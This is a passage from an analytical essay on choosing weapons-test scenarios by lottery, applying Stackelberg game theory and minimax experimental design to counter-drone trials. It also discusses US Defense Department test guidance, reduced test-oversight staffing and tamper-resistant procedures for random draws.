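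Deterring the attacker may still cost more than tolerating some attacks. In the paper's illustrative example, $v$ is 4, the other quantities start at 1 and the defender loses 8 per unit of time while an attacker is using a flaw. Without new investment, the attacker succeeds half the time and the defender's expected loss is 4. If raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one costs 2, the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs 3.43. The best plan raises discovery to 1.09 and repair to 1.63. The attacker still succeeds a third of the time, but investment and expected losses total 3.03. Majumdar and Chavan did not estimate these figures from attacks, so the example illustrates the trade-off but can't be used to decide what a real defender should spend.

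### A weapons trial in two rounds

A weapons tester can use the same cycle of testing, updating and committing to a new plan. Suppose the counter-drone trial has two rounds of two tests, every scenario starts with a flaw, and tests and repairs are perfect. The table gives the expected harm if the enemy attacks after the second round:

| Plan | Enemy knows only the odds | Enemy also learns the first pair | Enemy learns both pairs |
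|---|---|---|---|
| Original lottery in both rounds | 3.18 | 3.56 | 6.25 |
| Original lottery, then a new lottery over untested scenarios | 1.89 | 1.91 | 5.50 |
| Swarm and town first, then a lottery over the rest | 1.79 | 1.79 | 4.96 |
| Swarm and town first, then night and fog | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Recalculating the lottery after the first round cuts the expected harm from 3.18 to 1.89. If the enemy doesn't learn the second draw, the best of these four plans is to test the two most harmful scenarios openly and save the lottery for the last round, which leaves the tester only one draw to keep secret.

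If both rounds stay secret, one lottery over sets of four scenarios lowers expected harm slightly, to 1.49. But drawing both rounds together can be risky if the first one leaks. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two rangers guard four areas at three times of day, using only three possible schedules. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always identify an unguarded area in the afternoon.

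Suppose instead that each scenario has a 50% chance of a flaw and a test finds 70% of flaws. If the swarm and night tests find no flaws, the swarm's expected harm falls from 5 to 2.3, slightly below the 2.5 for fog. The new lottery covers the town with probability 0.84, fog with 0.49, the swarm with 0.41 and the unfamiliar drone with 0.26. An enemy who knows the first results but not the second draw can expect to cause 1.64 in harm, compared with 2.20 if the tester repeats the first-round lottery.

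Adapting is even simpler when failures are not strategic, because nobody exploits the tester's rule for choosing tests. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) describes a method that updates its estimates of how a product degrades during testing and uses them to choose the next stress level.

### What a patient follower can learn

A contractor who faces several rounds can also use them to mislead the tester. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that fits a tester with one test per round. The contractor's payoffs match those in the first example with unequal stakes, 3 for neglecting function A without being caught and 1 for function B, but the tester loses 1 from either miss. A tester who knows these payoffs again uses coverages of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the contractor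 expects to gain 0.75 and the tester expects to lose 0.25.

If the tester has to learn the payoffs by watching the contractor, the contractor can behave as if A were also worth only 1. The tester then covers both equally. The contractor neglects A and expects a payoff of 1.5, while the tester's loss doubles to 0.5. The tester can't distinguish this contractor from one who really values A and B equally.

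Gan and colleagues prove that a follower in such games can always do best by getting the defender to play the maximin strategy, the cautious plan that requires no information about the follower. In the regression-testing game, this would raise the developer's payoff from 2.46 to 5 and lower the tester's from 0.61 to −1. Keeping the harm figures secret may not help either. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower who starts without knowing the leader's payoffs can learn to manipulate the leader by observing the leader's successive commitments.

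The tester can respond by announcing in advance how it will use what it learns. In the example, it could promise to cover B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5 whenever A and B appear equally valuable. To keep up the pretence, the contractor would then have to neglect B, for a payoff of only about 0.5, compared with 0.75 for behaving honestly. The tester can also change its plan only slightly after each result. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, find that this makes deception less worthwhile but slows learning.

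How much learning helps the leader depends on how much the follower can distort its behaviour. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who estimates a follower's private information from noisy observations. Without manipulation, the leader's total loss from not knowing this information grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the follower's capacity to manipulate grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the total loss, and the average loss per round does not fall to zero. Manipulation can occasionally help the leader, as in the paper's example where it partly cancels a bias in the leader's estimates.

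Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, they prove that in games with random payoffs and many possible types of follower, a leader can very probably gain from learning even when the follower is fully strategic. Their result requires the leader to maximise its average payoff and commit to its future policy. They note that learning generally doesn't help a leader who cares only about the worst case. If the leader doesn't commit, a follower may hold back early to avoid harder demands later, which economists call the ratchet effect. A contractor might let a weapon perform modestly in its first trial for the same reason.

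Weapons testers can therefore rely more on what they learn from a trial about flaws than on what they seem to learn about the contractor's motives. But if the software changes between rounds, the contractor can exploit even a sensible rule such as "don't repeat a scenario that has passed". Once the swarm and the town have passed, the contractor can neglect them, knowing that nobody will check them again. With the payoffs from the earlier example of a neglectful developer, each of the two scenarios needs a coverage of at least one quarter to deter this neglect. In the two-round trial, reserving that coverage raises the expected harm from 1.79 to 2.43.

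## US military test plans: the fixed experiment and what a lottery would add

No military tester is publicly known to have used a Stackelberg lottery to choose scenarios. The Pentagon keeps many test plans secret, so such a case could exist, but its published guidance relies on designed experiments. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. The drone example has only 13,824 scenarios. Testers use statistics and simulation to reduce the number of scenarios, and they normally settle which ones to use in a live trial before it starts.

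### How testers choose scenarios

The guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the weapon. It is advisory, but department regulations require the statistical approach it describes. A tester first lists the conditions that could affect the weapon. Statisticians call each condition a factor and each of its possible values a level, so jamming in the drone example is a factor with four levels. The tester then works out which factors the test range can control, draws up a table of runs and chooses the analysis.

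Designed experiments come in several standard forms. A factorial design runs every combination of factor levels, or a balanced fraction of them. In an optimal design, a computer picks the runs that make the estimates as precise as possible under a chosen model, which helps when the test range can't stage some combinations. Simulations often call for a space-filling design, which spreads the runs over the full span of conditions. A simulation with no random element gives the same result every time it runs under the same conditions, so repeating a run adds no information.

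The Department of Defense recommends alternating between cheap, fast simulations and expensive live tests. The simulations can cover a huge number of scenarios, but they make simplifying assumptions. Testers use them to find the limits of the weapon's performance and save live tests for scenarios near those limits, because a test that the weapon is sure to pass or fail provides little evidence. If live results disagree with the simulation, testers correct it and repeat the process. This is a form of sequential testing, in which each round builds on earlier results. It is a sensible way to choose which scenarios to test live, but an error in the simulation can rule out a dangerous scenario before anyone tests it live.

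Operational testing comes later and checks whether the weapon works for its military users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for systems that use AI. Testers must base the trial's scope on an assessment of risks to the mission and prioritise test cases in their plans. The manual suggests methods such as combinatorial testing, an established shortcut that covers interactions among conditions. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover a language model that recommends targets.

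One rule in the manual does resemble the examination game. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that nobody can tune the system to that set. But testers don't have to choose the data by lottery, and the manual tells them to use existing scenarios, such as those from defence planning. A contractor with long experience of military programmes may be able to guess many of these scenarios.

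Testers also use fuzz testing with random inputs and adversarial testing with simulated enemies. Neither method commits the tester to odds that a developer or an enemy can respond to. The Department of Defense warns that the assumptions behind the simulated enemies may not match real threats, and the same is true of the assumptions behind the payoffs in a Stackelberg game.

### Fewer people to check the plans

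Test plans for programmes on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must go through the review and approval procedures in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). These procedures wouldn't rule out a lottery, because the Director's office could approve the list of possible scenarios, the odds and the method of drawing instead of a single set of runs, though someone would have to check all three.

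The office now has far fewer people for that work. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that a reorganisation ordered in May 2025 had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. According to GAO figures in a letter from critics of the cuts, released in August by Senator Warren's office (2026), civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to almost six, though this ratio leaves out military staff.

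The reorganisation also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the department's raw test data, and the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months. The institute also produced the handbook on statistical design that the guidebook recommends for checking simulations against live tests. An office that has lost statisticians will probably find an unusual test plan harder to assess than a standard one.

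Some programmes avoid this review. By February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition were on the oversight list. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five, but according to the letter it had acted on none of them by August.

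The office has also taken its public annual reports off its website. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but critics say they could lead to costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

### What a fixed design does well

A designed experiment can provide information about scenarios that nobody has run. Suppose there are four conditions with two levels each: day or night, no jamming or jamming, clear or rain, and open country or town. Code the levels as −1 and +1 in that order, and suppose the distance at which the weapon recognises a drone is

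$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + b_4x_4 + \text{noise}.$$

The tester has eight runs for 16 combinations. A standard choice is the eight combinations for which $x_1x_2x_3x_4 = 1$. Four of these runs are by day and four by night, and each of the other three conditions is split evenly within each group. The same holds for every condition, so all eight runs help to estimate every effect.

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the predicted distance is

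$$\sigma\sqrt{5/8} = 0.79\,\sigma$$

for all 16 combinations, including the eight that the tester skipped. Without a model, a single run measures its own combination with an error of $\sigma$ and reveals nothing about the others.

The tester can calculate this precision before booking the range. A buyer who needs a standard error of $\sigma/2$ can see that the trial needs about 20 runs. Two competing weapons can face the same eight combinations, which makes the comparison fair. The tester has also recorded the reasons for each run in advance, so it is hard to accuse them afterwards of choosing easy scenarios. If the weapon later fails in a scenario that a lottery left out, the tester will find the omission hard to defend, even if the odds were sensible.

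But the results for untested combinations depend on the model. Suppose the weapon fails only under jamming in daytime rain over a town. That combination is not among the eight tested, and the model predicts a normal distance there with the usual small standard error. A developer who has seen the plan also knows that the tester will never run that combination. This is a serious weakness for learned software, whose failures can depend on unusual combinations of conditions.

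### Random order is not random selection

Testers often randomize the order of their runs. If they ran all the daytime scenarios first, the crew would have more practice for the night ones, and analysts could mistake the effect of practice for an effect of darkness. A random order makes this much less likely. Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, cites three reasons statisticians give for randomizing: to avoid bias, to estimate error and to make exact statistical tests possible.

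Randomizing the run order doesn't change which scenarios the tester includes. In the fixed design above, eight combinations still have a coverage probability of 1 and eight have 0. A random order therefore doesn't deter a developer from neglecting one of the missing eight. An official who describes a test plan as "randomized" may mean only the order, so it is worth asking whether the scenarios were also chosen at random.

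### When random designs beat fixed ones

Some of the best arguments for random selection come from minimax design theory, the study of how to design experiments with the smallest worst-case error. Kallus (2020), in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, describes an experiment as a zero-sum game against Nature. The experimenter divides $n$ units equally between two treatments, and Nature chooses the units' expected outcomes to make the comparison as inaccurate as possible.

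Suppose a tester compares old and new software in four engagements, two with each version. Two of the engagements are harder, but the tester doesn't know which. There are three ways to divide the four into pairs. If the tester settles on one division, Nature can put both hard engagements in the same pair, and the comparison will then confuse difficulty with the effect of the software. Tossing a coin to decide which pair gets the new version doesn't help, because the error is equally large either way. If the tester instead draws one of the three divisions at random, the hard engagements are paired together only a third of the time, so the average squared error from this source falls to a third. In general, with $n$ engagements, a single division can make this part of the squared error $n-1$ times as large as full randomization does, or 39 times as large for forty engagements.

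Full randomization is the best plan when the tester has no information to distinguish the units. If the tester knows something about the outcomes, the best plan is usually still a lottery, but one with fewer possible divisions of the units or unequal chances. If the tester knows the exact pattern of difficulty, a single division is enough.

The order of moves matters here, as it does in the testing game. Kallus explains that randomizing helps only because the experimenter announces the odds first and Nature responds. If Nature first announced how likely each pattern was, the experimenter could calculate a best division, and a lottery would not reduce the error further. A tester who knows where accidental flaws are likely is in that position. But the theorem is about which treatment each unit receives, so it supports a lottery over scenarios only by analogy.

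*Minimax experimental design* (Dereziński, Clarkson and colleagues, 2019) addresses which cases to test. The tester can carry out only some of $n$ possible runs, whose results are unknown, and wants to find the linear model with $d$ coefficients that best fits all $n$ results. A fixed set of runs works well if the results follow such a model with uncorrelated noise of equal variance. It can mislead if the results can be anything, because they may look normal in the chosen runs and be very bad in all the others.

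A random design gives a guarantee for any results, even ones that an adversary has chosen, as long as the adversary can't change them after the draw. It draws the first $d$ runs as a group, favouring groups whose conditions differ widely, and then draws the rest independently, with better odds for unusual conditions. The estimate is unbiased. Its expected squared error over all $n$ cases is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the best linear model, provided the number of runs is at least some constant times

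$$d\log n + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

This guarantee isn't much use to a tester with forty runs. In the drone example, a model with separate effects for the levels of each condition has 20 coefficients. Even if the unknown constant is 1, the first term alone comes to about 190 runs. The guarantee also covers only the overall fit. One disastrous scenario among 13,824 would hardly change the best model, so a tester could meet the guarantee without finding it.

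Waite and Woods (2022), in *Minimax Efficient Random Experimental Design Strategies*, consider a model that is wrong in some unknown way. Azriel reports that they constructed a random design with a smaller worst-case error than its fixed counterpart, and that the statistician Douglas Wiens had earlier shown that fixed designs have infinite worst-case error in this setting.

To see how an error could be infinite, suppose the tester fits a straight line to the recognition distance at different heights. The true curve can depart from the line, but the average squared departure over all heights has a limit. If the tester always flies the target drones at 50 and 500 metres, the curve can have tall, thin spikes at exactly those heights. The spikes barely affect the average, but they ruin every measurement. Test heights drawn at random would almost never hit them. A contractor who tunes a weapon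 to two announced test heights creates such spikes, though they seem unlikely to occur naturally.

Azriel works out the best random design for large numbers of runs. Let $x$ run from −1 at the lowest height to 1 at the highest. If the variance of the noise is no greater than the limit on the squared departure, the tester should draw heights from the density

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1+3x^2}{4}.$$

The extremes are then four times as likely to be drawn as the middle, but any height can be drawn. The analysis corrects for the uneven odds by giving less weight to results from heights that are drawn more often. In simulations with quadratic and cubic curves, the random design generally did better than the fixed minimax design. The two designs become the same as the noise grows, so a tester with noisy measurements may gain little from randomizing.

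When the tester has a finite list of heights, the worst-case error is finite but can still be large. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, calculates the trade-off between variance and bias for a straight line over 40 evenly spaced settings. Putting half the runs at each end gives about a third less variance than spreading them evenly over all 40, but 20 times the worst-case squared bias. Wiens also shows how to find the designs in between, which minimize variance for a given limit on bias, or bias for a given limit on variance. These are all fixed designs, so a tester who worries only about a wrong model can get some protection without a lottery.

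### What the insurance costs

The counter-drone trial, with its six scenarios and two tests, shows what a lottery costs when flaws are accidental. Suppose the weapon has one flaw, equally likely to be in any scenario, and that tests and repairs are perfect. The expected harm that escapes is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_i h_i(1-c_i).$$

Testing the swarm and the town every time leaves the other four scenarios, with harms of 6, 5, 4 and 2, so the expected harm is 17/6, or 2.83. The lottery that was best against an enemy gives 3.30, and a lottery with equal odds gives 3.89. The table also includes two plans that always test the swarm and draw the other scenario at random:

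| Plan | Expected harm from one accidental flaw | Expected harm from an enemy who knows only the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Always the swarm and the town | 2.83 | 6.00 |
| Always the swarm; the town five times in six, otherwise night | 2.89 | 5.00 |
| Always the swarm; the town 49%, night 32%, fog 19% | 3.03 | 4.07 |
| The game's lottery | 3.30 | 3.56 |
| Equal odds for all six | 3.89 | 6.67 |

Compared with the fixed pair, the game's lottery therefore raises expected harm by 0.47 if the flaw is accidental and lowers it by 2.44 if an enemy is looking for gaps. The lottery has the lower expected harm overall if the chance of facing such an enemy is above about 16%. Equal odds are worse than the fixed pair in both columns, so they are a poor way to randomize.

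A lottery can also reduce expected harm when there is no enemy if the tester is wrong about where flaws occur, as in the two-scenario example at the start. If there is really a 50% chance that the flaw is in the night scenario and a 10% chance for each of the others, the expected harm is 4.10 with the fixed pair and 3.41 with the game's lottery. A tester who knew those chances would always test night and the swarm, which would lower the expected harm to 1.90.

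### A fixed core and a random reserve

In the table's single-die plan, the tester always runs the swarm and replaces the town with the night scenario if the die shows a one. This raises the expected harm from an accidental flaw by only 0.06 and lowers the harm an enemy can expect to cause by one point. Each further step towards the game's lottery adds more accidental harm and reduces enemy harm by less. Among the plans in the table, the fixed pair is best if the chance of facing an enemy is below 5%, the die from 5% to about 13%, the reserve with three scenarios from there to about 35%, and the full lottery above that.

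If the enemy learns the draw, the die also raises expected harm only slightly, from 6 with the fixed pair to 6.33. The game's lottery with systematic sampling raises it to 8.32.

A fixed core of test runs fits existing practice well. Test plans should stress a weapon to at least the limits of its expected missions, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. The runs that do this can form the core, and the tester can choose the rest by lottery.

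The reserve could also check the simulations that shortened the list. Suppose the tester saves three live runs for scenarios drawn at random from those that the simulation dismissed as safe. If the weapon fails in a fifth of those scenarios, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three runs will fail. Three clean runs would not prove much, but one failure would cast doubt on the whole shortened list. The draw has to be random because a tester who picked the three by hand might well rely on the same assumptions as the simulation.

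### Lotteries among equally precise designs

A tester who needs the statistical model can randomize without giving up precision. In the example with four conditions, the tester ran the eight combinations whose product is +1. The other eight, whose product is −1, are balanced in the same way and give the same standard error, $0.79\,\sigma$, for all 16 predicted distances.

Suppose the tester tosses a coin to choose between the two designs after the developer has finished work. Each of the 16 combinations then has a coverage of one half, so a developer who neglects one combination faces a one-half chance that it will be tested. Under the fixed design, the developer could avoid that risk by neglecting a combination that the design leaves out. If a flaw is accidental and equally likely to be in any combination, both plans have a one-half chance of testing the flawed combination. The coin toss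 therefore adds protection against deliberate neglect without weakening the test, because neither design is better than the other to begin with.

The same method works on a larger scale. Six two-level conditions give 64 combinations, which standard methods divide into four equally precise designs of 16 runs. Drawing one of the four at random gives every combination a one-in-four chance of being tested. If some combinations matter much more than others, the four designs may no longer be equally valuable, and the lottery could again select a less valuable design than the best one available.

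Real ranges rarely allow such neat divisions. The tester can instead set a limit on the variance, have a computer list many designs that meet it, and solve the game over that list. Wiens's calculations could help set the limit by showing how much bias the tester must accept for a given variance. Drawing a design from the list gives somewhat less precision than using the single best design, but the buyer knows in advance the largest variance that any draw can produce under the assumed model.

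The tester should wait until every contractor has submitted a finished design, then draw the scenarios once and test all the competing weapons on them. If one contractor's weapon faced the swarm and another's faced a single drone, the results would reflect luck as much as quality.

### Booking the range and approving the tests

A fixed plan with two scenarios needs two sets of targets, two safety reviews and two range bookings. If the tester draws scenarios by lottery at the last minute, all the scenarios in the draw must be ready. Suppose preparing a scenario costs half as much as running it. The game's lottery prepares five scenarios and runs two, which costs the same as preparing and running three fixed ones. Always testing the swarm, the town and night lets an enemy cause harm of 5, compared with 3.56 under the lottery, but it cuts the expected harm from an accidental flaw to 1.83. At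 these costs, the lottery is worthwhile only if the chance of facing an enemy is above one half.

Drawing the scenarios earlier removes most of that cost. If the concern is a developer who neglects some scenarios, the tester can draw as soon as the developer hands over a finished design, then prepare only the scenarios drawn. This delays testing if the range has a long waiting list. If the concern is an enemy, an early draw also leaves more time for the selection to leak.

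Safety reviewers have to approve every scenario that the lottery might select. CNAS has called for test safety policies that account for the particular features of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly to make testing more efficient. Approving the whole pool in one review would also help a lottery. But reviewers may never approve some scenarios, and those would have no coverage. If reviewers refused to approve the attack over a town, an enemy could always cause a harm of 8 there, whatever odds the tester gave the other scenarios. The fixed plan would have the same problem.

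Simulation can fill part of this gap, and the Department of Defense wants testers to use it for rare and dangerous conditions. It also makes last-minute draws much cheaper. The tester would have to assume a lower detection probability for simulated scenarios, since a simulation can miss a flaw that a live run would reveal.

### Proving that the draw was honest

Nobody can tell from one result whether a draw was fair. The swarm test has a coverage of 0.644 in the game's lottery, so a fair draw leaves it out about one time in three. If a programme manager who dislikes the test secretly redraws once whenever it comes up, its real coverage falls to 0.41. An enemy who knows this can expect to cause a harm of 5.85 in the swarm scenario, almost the same as with the fixed pair.

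Researchers have redrawn random assignments without any bad intent. Kallus describes experimenters who kept pressing the "recalculate" key in Excel until an assignment looked balanced. Statisticians later made this a formal method with a stated rule for which assignments to accept. Testers could likewise remove unacceptable plans before the draw and calculate the odds for those that remain.

A simple procedure would make cheating harder:

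1. The tester and the oversight office sign the list of plans, the odds and a table that converts any number between 0 and 1 into a plan, like the one in the counter-drone trial.
2. Each of them seals a random number between 0 and 1 in an envelope.
3. After the developer hands over the finished design, a third party opens both envelopes, adds the numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The table then gives the plan.
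4. Once the draw no longer needs to stay secret, the office releases the envelopes and the table.

Neither side can steer the result alone, because every value of the final number is equally likely as long as one of the numbers is truly random and independent of the other. The Department of Defense already requires programmes to set up a rough equivalent of the third party, a "trusted agent" that helps testers build and maintain their test data.

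Auditors could also compare draws across programmes. Over forty draws with a coverage of 0.644, the hardest scenario should come up about 26 times, plus or minus three. If managers secretly redrew once whenever it appeared, it would come up about 17 times, and an auditor would probably notice. But auditors would need records from many programmes, and now that the test office has withdrawn its public reports, people outside the government would have little chance of doing this check.
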